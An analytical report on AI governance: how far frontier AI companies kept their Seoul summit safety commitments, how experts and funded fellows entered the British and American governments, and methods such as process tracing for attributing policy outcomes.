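*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American research organisation that tests frontier models, names 12 companies that have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the 20 signatories as failures, including all three Chinese companies.

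Companies had until 10 February 2025 to publish their frameworks (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*). xAI published a draft that day. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 had not done everything they promised. METR's list of companies with published frameworks had 11 entries while xAI's framework was still a draft, and NVIDIA became the twelfth. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found no others in September 2026, so the companies that had published nothing seem to have felt little pressure to catch up.

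Some of them build capable models, including Zhipu, whose open model GLM-5.2 was only months behind closed frontier models in AISI's cyber tests. A published plan for handling severe risks before release would be particularly useful for such a model.

### How good the frameworks are

The promise also required each company's document to set thresholds and say when the company would stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the 12 frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all three. By this measure, fewer than a third of the signatories had written down the central parts of what they promised, and Anthropic later removed one of the three elements from its framework.

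The most detailed scoring comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0 per cent, if the framework does not mention the practice, to 100 per cent, and firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the risk governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

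Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, which makes it hard to establish that a model has crossed a threshold.

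Companies promised much less in the Seoul text than a nuclear operator has to do, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company kept 18 per cent of its promises. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. A framework shows what a company says it will do, and what the company actually does may be better or worse.

xAI did worse than its documents suggested. Its draft contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and it published no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

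### What happened to the frameworks afterwards

The Seoul text lets a company change its approach if it explains the change. To see whether companies explained their changes, Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments. Zhu then checked whether the company's own announcement or list of changes disclosed each important change.

About three quarters of the important changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 commitments, and counting these, slightly under half of all the changes were weakenings. Companies failed to identify 64 per cent of the changes that their accounts should have covered, meaning that the account either left out the change or mentioned only its general subject. They left out 30 per cent completely. They were more open about improvements, failing to identify 52 per cent of strengthenings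 compared with 70 per cent of weakenings.

Google DeepMind had a threshold for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, which it illustrated as doubling the rate of progress from 2020 to 2024. It later removed the figure and the dates, but said it had "sharpened" its thresholds. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling government access to its models. The next version of its safety framework made outside testing discretionary, and OpenAI left this out of its list of 12 changes. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing an account of any of the revisions, which seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to explain changes publicly.

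These figures depend on many small judgements about wording. Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When two other models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, but they agreed that most changes were weakenings. That finding is therefore more reliable than the 64 per cent figure.

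### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. According to TIME, it published a short model card 22 days later and added details of specific tests on 28 April. In August, the campaign group PauseAI published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promise. It was signed by 63 British parliamentarians, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

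Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI had tested the model. It also told TIME that AISI had received the model only after release. Google had earlier explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental", although it had already opened the model to all its free users.

The accusation is stronger on openness than on testing. The companies promised to assess risks before release, and Google said it had done so. They did not clearly promise to let a government test every model first, so Google may have technically kept its promise even though it gave AISI the model late. But the delay meant AISI could not find flaws before customers started using the model.

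Google had a weaker defence on the promise to explain how outsiders take part. It did not name AISI as a tester of the model until August, although journalists had already asked. PauseAI called this an explicit violation, whereas it accused Google of breaking only the spirit of the promise on risk assessment. The Seoul text sets no deadline for such an explanation, so Google could say it was late rather than in breach.

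When an MP asked about Google's compliance with its commitments, a British technology minister did not say whether the company had complied. The minister's written answer, *Google* (Clark, 2025), said that the government expected signatories to stand by their agreements and welcomed Google's latest framework, and that AISI was talking to developers.

The promise had some effect. It gave parliamentarians a specific text to quote, and Google named AISI as a tester when it responded to their letter. But Google risked only embarrassment, and other companies also interpreted their promises loosely. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul text applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company can use this defence whenever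 it already sells a better model.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic wrote the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause the development and release of its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before the models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026.

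Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This is a serious argument, because a careful company that stops work may lose customers and influence to a careless one, and the public may be no safer.

A joint promise is supposed to let each company pause without falling behind the others. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. If Anthropic had trusted them to keep that promise, it would have had less reason to fear pausing alone. Its decision therefore suggests that Anthropic, one of the best-informed signatories, did not expect the promise to restrain the others. Even if every signatory had complied, some competition would have remained, because DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

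It is unclear whether Anthropic broke the Seoul promise itself. The text lets companies change how they meet the commitments and requires them to explain their approach publicly, which Anthropic did. But one of the commitments is to refuse to develop a model that they cannot make safe enough, so Anthropic may have changed the commitment rather than how it meets it. Nobody has the authority to decide which reading is right. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a similar point about a smaller revision in May 2025, when no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences.

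Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also adds a safety roadmap and provides for risk reports with external review, which could give outsiders more information than before. By Zhu's count, the revision added 26 commitments and strengthened four, but weakened, removed or relocated 56. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might loosen its rules if competitors did not adopt similar ones.

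Less than two months later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, so a company can evidently hold back a model without a promise to pause. But a company can also withdraw such a promise when its view of the competition changes. A country such as Britain or Australia then loses a protection through a decision its government has no say in.

### Would the companies have written frameworks anyway?

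Three companies published frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic's dates from 2023, OpenAI published its first version that December, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the summit. The UK government said the companies would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". DeepMind may have timed its framework for Seoul, but the idea of publishing one predates the summit.

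The other nine wrote their first framework after the summit, so any effect of the promise should show up mainly among them.

| Group | Published a framework | Average SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| Signed without having one | 9 of 17 | 16% (for the nine) |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed | 0 of 2 | None |

The averages here come from Stelling and colleagues' scores. At first sight, the table suggests that signing made a company much more likely to publish a framework, and that frameworks written after signing were less thorough. xAI published its draft on the day of the deadline, which also suggests that signing had an effect.

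But the companies that signed already differed from those that did not. A company that already planned to write a framework gave up little by signing, and one that disliked the idea could stay away. The same problem arises with an earlier set of American promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed and found an average of 52 per cent. The first companies to sign generally scored higher than later ones, which the paper suggests may be because their existing practices already fitted the promises.

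The two companies that never signed are also a poor comparison group. Both are Chinese and answer to a different government, and the three Chinese companies that did sign published nothing either. According to a Carnegie article linked from METR's list, Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, have made similar promises at home, so the two non-signers may have faced similar pressure. Western companies had another reason to write a framework, because the EU was drafting rules that would require one.

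The Seoul summit probably led some companies to publish a framework sooner, and perhaps led a few to publish one they would not otherwise have written. Internal emails that mentioned the deadline would be much better evidence of this than the table. There is less reason to think that the summit changed how companies handle dangerous models, especially since the frameworks written afterwards were mostly the weaker ones.

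### Promises made since Seoul

Companies at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages. Better tests could expose the weaker safeguards that the institutes' joint tests found in languages other than English. But the companies added nothing to their Seoul promises about thresholds or stopping development.

Six companies that had already signed the Seoul commitments promised more in the White House accord of September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA agreed to have their safety controls checked by an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The internal checks would fill a gap, since Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 frameworks no marks for internal audit.

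The accord is also voluntary, and audits may achieve less than they seem to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model of developers racing each other. In the model, if audits make safety research more productive, developers respond to the lower risk by racing faster. This cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain, so most of the benefit remains, though real companies may behave differently.

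### From promise to law

Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a voluntary promise can be the first stage of regulation. Companies work out how to keep it, their methods become normal practice, and legislators then make the practice compulsory. Courts can also use normal practice to decide whether a company was negligent. On this view, a weak promise in 2024 could still lower risk several years later.

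The laws that followed resemble the Seoul text. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must keep a safety framework with measurable levels of risk, review it at least once a year, and send each update to the EU AI Office within five business days. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, including how they set thresholds, and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

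GovAI says that company frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws. This is evidence that the frameworks influenced the laws, but only weak evidence that the summit did. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted one eight months before the Seoul summit, so legislators could have copied the companies directly. The summit may have helped by showing that companies on several continents would accept the same basic duties, which made it harder to call those duties impractical. The evidence for the summit's influence would be much stronger if the people who drafted the laws said they had relied on the Seoul text.

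The laws also share a weakness with the summit promise, because companies still write most of the rules they must follow. A developer in California can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Eight weeks after the Californian law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It is uncertain whether that promise would have been legally enforceable even if the company had kept it, because Anthropic has a separate compliance framework whose wording closely follows the law. Zhu found that companies left 67 per cent of changes unannounced after January 2026, compared with 60 per cent before, but there were too few revisions to tell whether the law caused the change.

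Britain, which helped to arrange the Seoul promise, has no equivalent law. People there may still benefit if California or the EU makes a developer handle its models more carefully. But regulators in Sacramento or Brussels would decide whether the developer had broken its framework. British ministers could only ask the company to explain itself, which was all they could do about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

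## What do outside experts change when they join a government?

Outside experts gave the British government the ability to test frontier models, an ability it almost entirely lacked before 2023. Their effect on policy is much harder to determine, because ministers and legislators seldom say whose advice they followed. In the United States, universities and charities pay some of these experts, and critics have argued since at least 2022 about whose interests they serve.

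### Ways into government

In 2023 two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways to govern new technology, joined Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce on secondment to design tests of models' effects on society.

The American equivalent of secondment is governed by the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA). According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the federal personnel office (OPM), an agency can borrow someone from a university, a state government or an eligible non-profit for up to two years, then extend the posting by two more. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays. The borrowed expert can lead a project but cannot appraise or discipline federal staff. The agreement should guarantee a return to the old job or a comparable one. If the expert leaves the home employer, the posting ends at once.

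GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found that the Office of Personnel Management lacked the data to count how many people the American government borrows. The partial figures in Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022) are small. The General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing, took 92 people in five years, and the Army reported 174. These figures cover experts of every kind. Officials told GAO that few people knew about the programme, and the Pentagon's research agency said that limits on pay made it harder to attract the people it wanted.

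Fellowships add a third party, a non-profit that selects and trains the expert and pays their salary from donations, while a government office or a legislator provides the work. The categories overlap because American fellowship schemes can use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) to place people in agencies.

| Route | Who pays | Who directs the work | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
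| Secondment | Home employer, host or both | Host | The expert can usually go back |
| IPA posting | Home employer, agency or both | Agency | Return to the old job or a similar one |
| Funded fellowship | A non-profit, from donations | Host office | Some hosts hire the fellow |
| Fixed-term job | Government | Government | Rules may restrict the next job |

Institutes can also lend staff to each other. Britain and Canada agreed in May 2024 to create secondment routes between their institutes, and Britain and the United States said in September 2025 that AISI and CAISI would exchange talent. There seems to be no public information on how many people have moved under either agreement or who pays them.

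### The recruits of 2023

When Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, its parent department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate that April to join. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of combined frontier AI experience, compared with Rajkumar's three years.

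The AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). A head count is a more useful measure of a team than total years of experience, because ten people with five years each and 25 people with two years each have the same total.

The early recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three research groups concerned with the risks of advanced AI: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research before the Bletchley summit. All appointees had to follow the department's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy and the civil service's rules on jobs taken after leaving government.

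The taskforce also worked with outside organisations while it was still hiring. ARC Evals (later METR), which had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, helped assess risks for the summit. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on the cyber risks of frontier models.

Hogarth credited civil servants with much of this speed. The prime minister released a senior member of his private office, Ollie Ilott, to direct the taskforce, and the data science team at 10 Downing Street supplied computing infrastructure. The summit also gave everyone a deadline. Equally good researchers without the prime minister's support would probably have waited longer for contracts and computers.

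By the time of the summit, the taskforce had researchers, partners and the companies' promise of access. Its best documented products came later. By early 2024, AISI had tested a frontier model before its release. That May, it published its first technical results, from tests of models already available to the public, and released Inspect, free software that anyone can use to test a model.

A department with one frontier researcher could not have done this with its own staff. The realistic alternative was to pay contractors such as ARC Evals, which was already available. Contractors could have run many of the same tests, but they would probably have found it harder to work with classified knowledge about weapons, and the government would have learned less about how to judge the results.

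### Three people who stayed

Jade Leung joined the taskforce in October 2023 and was AISI's chief technology officer by May 2024. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The prime minister could then get advice from someone who had overseen tests of the models, without waiting for a department to summarise the results. Her appointment did not lead to the AI bill that the government had promised, but her advice is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether she argued for one.

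Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined AISI in April 2024, and he later became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he says he asked what he would work on, since others already had the evaluations covered. He was asked "What do you think?" in return, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He then spent most of his time on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) for models that might escape human control. This is unusually specific evidence that an expert changed what an institute did, but it is Irving's own account, in an article that ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

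Ilott, a career civil servant, became AISI's founding director and was later promoted to interim director general for AI in the parent department. Adam Beaumont, who replaced him at AISI in 2025, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Outsiders led most of AISI's science in its first two years, but people from inside the government ran the organisation and dealt with ministers, so any credit for what AISI achieved belongs to both groups.

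### The counterfactual of a placement

An expert's contribution to a government is smaller than their output there. It can be estimated as how much more they achieve than the person who might otherwise have held the post, minus what they would have added in another job.

Suppose an engineer joins an institute and in one year finds ten serious flaws in AI models, all of which the developers repair. If she had declined the job, the institute would have hired someone who found six. But she left a company's safety team, where she would have repaired three more flaws that year than her replacement there did. Counting only repairs, her move gained one:

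(10 − 6) − 3 = 1

If the institute could not have found anyone else, the six becomes zero and the gain rises to seven. If she would have repaired five more flaws at the company than her replacement did, the move was a small loss.

The early British hires seem to have filled posts that would otherwise have stayed empty. Without Rajkumar, the department would apparently have had no frontier researcher in the spring of 2023. Someone who joined a team of 30 a year later probably made less difference, since a larger and better-known institute could more easily find another candidate.

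Irving thought he could achieve much more at AISI than in a company's safety team, and all but one of the people he consulted agreed that AISI was the better choice. He also pointed out that safety work inside a company can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. If he is right, governments estimating the benefit of hiring such experts should subtract less for the work they give up. But people who have just changed jobs have a motive to believe they chose well, and Irving doesn't measure what he would have achieved by staying.

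The answer also depends on who is asking. A person who wins a fellowship should compare herself with the next applicant, who may be almost as good. For the donor, the right comparison is with what the host office would have had without the fellowship program, which may be no technical staff at all. The program can therefore be valuable even if each fellow is easy to replace.

### Fellowships in Washington

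The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, trains experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. It then helps them find one- or two-year placements in Congress, federal departments or think tanks, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Good Ventures, another of the couple's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

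Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the departments of defence and commerce, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. These counts don't measure what the fellows changed. Some evidence of that comes from profiles of former fellows that Horizon itself published. One fellow worked in support of export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both were offered further work in government, which suggests that their hosts valued them. But Horizon chose whom to profile, and it had little reason to choose fellows who did only routine work.

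Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. His office did not reply when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The fellow may have given Banks the idea, or Banks may have wanted a fellow because he already cared about chips. Many national security hawks supported export controls for their own reasons.

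TechCongress, an older scheme, publishes similar information about its placements. Its *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* included Ilona Bodnar, a data scientist who had worked at Google and joined the minority staff of the Senate's homeland security committee to work on cybersecurity. This shows that the committee gained a technical specialist, but not what she changed there. A better test would compare offices that received a fellow with offices that wanted one but did not get one. Fellows may choose the offices where they expect to achieve most, so a fair comparison would require the schemes to assign some placements at random.

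### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that more than a dozen fellows with salaries funded by Open Philanthropy were working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. He described fellows in the offices of three senators who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation. A fourth fellow had come directly from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning to license AI companies.

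Critics made two accusations, one of which concerned money. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a $30 million grant. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that a licensing system would favour the few companies able to meet its requirements. Open Philanthropy replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs mainly on those same rich companies, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropic work. One of Anthropic's founders had also publicly opposed licensing, which makes it less likely that the fellows were there to push for it on Anthropic's behalf.

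Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, feared that Horizon's fellows would draw Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Horizon said that it did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. However, Open Philanthropy had written in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Some fellows have since published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. A donor who funds AI and biosecurity specialists still influences which subjects Congress has experts on, even if every fellow thinks independently.

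Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues where their funders have policy interests. Such a rule would defeat the purpose of placing AI fellows, because it would keep those funded out of concern about AI from advising on it. The senators' offices replied that the senators made the decisions and senior staff supervised the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, argued that legislators without technical staff were more exposed to corporate lobbyists, and said he hoped permanent experts would eventually make fellowships unnecessary.

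In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked four federal bodies how they had met the deadlines in President Biden's AI order after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding* quotes his claim that large technology companies were influencing policy "from the inside". His letter to the Commerce Department relied on press reports and asked for the names needed to prove it. The letter also called Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, the head of the US AI Safety Institute, although Insurance Journal (2025) identifies Elizabeth Kelly as its first director. Cruz was right about the lack of disclosure, since agencies do not have to tell the Office of Personnel Management about postings made under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

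Ben Buchanan worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy, before joining the Biden White House under the IPA. There he helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cites documents showing that Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his time in government, and any influence Open Philanthropy had came through his earlier career. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The agreement between his policy and Anthropic's later position doesn't show that either caused the other.

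Federal ethics law covers people on IPA postings. According to OPM's summary, they may not take part in a matter if they, their immediate family or an organisation they are connected with has a financial interest in it. OPM lists no similar bar for the interests of the employer's donors. Publishing each borrowed expert's name, employer, funders and duties would let outsiders look for such financial ties while agencies kept the expert. David Skaggs, former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from.

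### The removal of Collin Burns

An expert employed by the government may also lose the job because of a former employer's politics. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, left after four days as head of CAISI in April 2026. The Pentagon had by then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

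The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose someone else. The accounts differ on whether he had started, but in both, the department selected him and then replaced him within days.

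Burns's past work at Anthropic raised a legitimate concern, because CAISI tests the company's models and a director might favour a former employer or hold a financial stake in it. Governments can normally handle such conflicts by making officials sell shares and stay out of certain decisions. Staying out of decisions about Anthropic would have been awkward for CAISI's director, because the company is one of the few whose models matter most. But almost anyone who has built frontier models has worked for one of those companies. Britain accepted the same problem when it hired Irving from DeepMind.

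Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that critics feared political changes to the institute's findings, while others hoped the institute would gain prominence and money.

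No one can know what Burns would have achieved, or whether CAISI would have kept publishing its research under him. His removal may matter more for its effect on recruitment. A researcher considering a move from an AI company to CAISI must give up a high salary, and now must also consider that the White House may object to the company they came from.

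## How can a policy result be traced to the people who pushed for it?

Researchers can often find good evidence that a group contributed to a government decision. Establishing how much of the result the group caused is much harder, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without the group. For example, Senator Jim Banks might have introduced his bill on AI chips even without his Horizon fellow.

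The *Magenta Book*, the UK Treasury's guidance on evaluating government programmes, describes two main kinds of method for finding out what a programme caused. Experimental and quasi-experimental methods estimate the size of a programme's effect by comparing people or places that received it with others that did not. Theory-based methods examine the steps by which a programme was supposed to work, and can show that it contributed to a result but not precisely how much. The Treasury suggests theory-based methods when no good comparison is available, as is usually the case with campaigns to change AI policy.

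### Process tracing

Process tracing investigates what caused the result in a single case. According to the UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026), the researcher sets out how a cause would have led to the result, works out what evidence each possible explanation would leave, and then looks for that evidence. A fact that would be equally likely under every explanation doesn't help the researcher choose between them.

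Suppose a think tank publishes a plan for a public body to test AI models. Six months later the government announces such a body, and the think tank says its plan caused the decision. But ministers might have made the same decision without it. Researchers can use four kinds of test to choose between these explanations.

Straw-in-the-wind evidence slightly favours one explanation. For example, the minister's speech may contain a phrase from the plan, but many people who work on AI use the same phrases.

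A hoop test is one that a true claim should almost always pass. For example, if a plan caused a department's decision, someone in the department must have known about the plan beforehand. Failing this test nearly rules the claim out, but passing it is only weak evidence for the claim, since departments receive many plans and ignore most of them.

A smoking gun, such as a draft cabinet paper that repeats an unusual arithmetical mistake from the plan, strongly confirms a claim of influence. Its absence weakens the claim only slightly, because most real influence leaves no such trace.

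A doubly decisive test can both confirm a claim and rule out the alternatives. A complete official file on the decision could provide such a test, because it would probably mention the plan as a reason if and only if it had been one, but outsiders seldom see such a file.

The same fact can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Liz Kendall's letter to businesses quoted AISI's Mythos test. This is strong evidence (a "smoking gun") that she used the test, but only weak evidence (a "straw in the wind") that she would not have written the letter without it. The claim that the test sped up repairs to government systems fails a "hoop test", a condition that must hold for the claim to be true, because the improvement came before the test.

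#### The Bayesian form

Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts numbers on these tests:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | cause) / P(evidence | no cause)

The prior odds are the researcher's odds that the claim is true before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the researcher's odds after seeing it. P(evidence | cause) is the probability of finding the evidence if the plan caused the decision, and P(evidence | no cause) is the probability of finding it if the plan did not.

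Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that the plan caused the decision. She then learns that the official who drafted the decision met the think tank a week earlier. She puts the chance of such a meeting at 0.6 if the plan caused the decision and 0.2 if it did not. Dividing 0.6 by 0.2 gives 3, so the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. If she had established that no meeting took place, she would have divided 0.4 by 0.8 instead, and the probability would have fallen to 33 per cent. A more sceptical colleague who started at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, would reach only 43 per cent after learning of the meeting.

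The table shows the same calculation for each of the four tests, starting from even odds. The chances of finding the evidence are hypothetical.

| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the plan was the cause | Chance if it was not | Claim's probability if found | Claim's probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Speech contains a phrase from the plan | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
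| Hoop | Records show the department had the plan before deciding | 0.95 | 0.5 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | Draft paper repeats the plan's mistake | 0.2 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | Official file gives the plan as a reason | 0.95 | 0.02 | 98% | 5% |

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Three independent straws like the one in the table would raise the probability from 50 to 77 per cent. But if three newspapers repeated the think tank's press release, they would count as one straw, and the probability should rise only to 60 per cent.

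Evidence that seems to fit a claim of influence can also count against it. If the think tank had published a plan identical to the government's only a week before the announcement, the more likely explanation would be that an official had told it what was coming, because governments take much longer than a week to prepare a new public body.

The 75 per cent is a degree of confidence that the plan caused the decision, not the think tank's share of the credit. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, from a toolkit on evaluation, explains that the method can show how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect. The researcher also has to define "cause" carefully, because two explanations can both be true. For example, the prime minister may have needed something to announce at a summit and used the think tank's plan because it was available. Evidence about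 the summit would then not count against the plan.

#### Where the probabilities come from

Researchers disagree about whether to use explicit numbers. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, took an earlier study of taxes on economic elites and replaced its named tests with Bayesian analysis, which they consider a better foundation. Sceptics think the numbers give a false impression of precision. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, defended the approach against doubts about whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The UK government warns in its annex that formulas can make findings harder to follow and that the result is only as sound as the probabilities behind it.

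Publishing the numbers at least lets readers try different ones. If the official in the example had been meeting most think tanks that month, the chance of a meeting if there was no influence might be 0.4 instead of 0.2, lowering the final probability from 75 per cent to 60.

In January 2013, evaluators applied process tracing to a campaign by civil society groups for free health care in Ghana, according to Oxfam's *Effectiveness Review Health for All Towards Free Universal Health Care in Ghana*. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) uses the same campaign to demonstrate contribution tracing, which adds the Bayesian calculation. In contribution tracing, everyone involved takes part in a kind of trial to agree what would prove or disprove the claim, and "critical friends" argue for other explanations. Agreeing on the tests in advance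 makes it harder for a campaign to treat every convenient fact as proof afterwards.

### Contribution analysis

Process tracing works best for narrow claims. Contribution analysis is used to investigate a whole programme, such as several years of a think tank's work. John Mayne described it in *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 guide from ILAC, an initiative on agricultural research. The method is built around a theory of change, which sets out the steps that should lead from the programme to its intended result and the assumptions behind each step.

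Mayne's method has six steps. The evaluator first defines the question, including how much confidence the decision requires and what else might have produced the result. She then writes the theory of change. For the think tank, the theory might be that officials read the plan, the minister accepts it, the Treasury pays for it and the new body gets access to AI models. She also lists what could go wrong at each stage.

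Next, she gathers the existing evidence and assembles it into a "contribution story", noting which links are weak. For example, she may have good evidence that officials read the plan but none that it affected the minister. In the fifth step, she collects new evidence on the weak links, perhaps by interviewing the minister's former staff, and in the sixth she revises the story. Mayne expected evaluators to repeat the later steps as they found further weaknesses.

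An evaluator can claim that the programme contributed if four conditions hold. The theory of change must be plausible and have the support of at least some of the main people involved. The programme must have carried out its activities, and the expected chain of results must have occurred. The evaluator must also have examined other influences and either shown that they made no significant contribution or acknowledged what they contributed.

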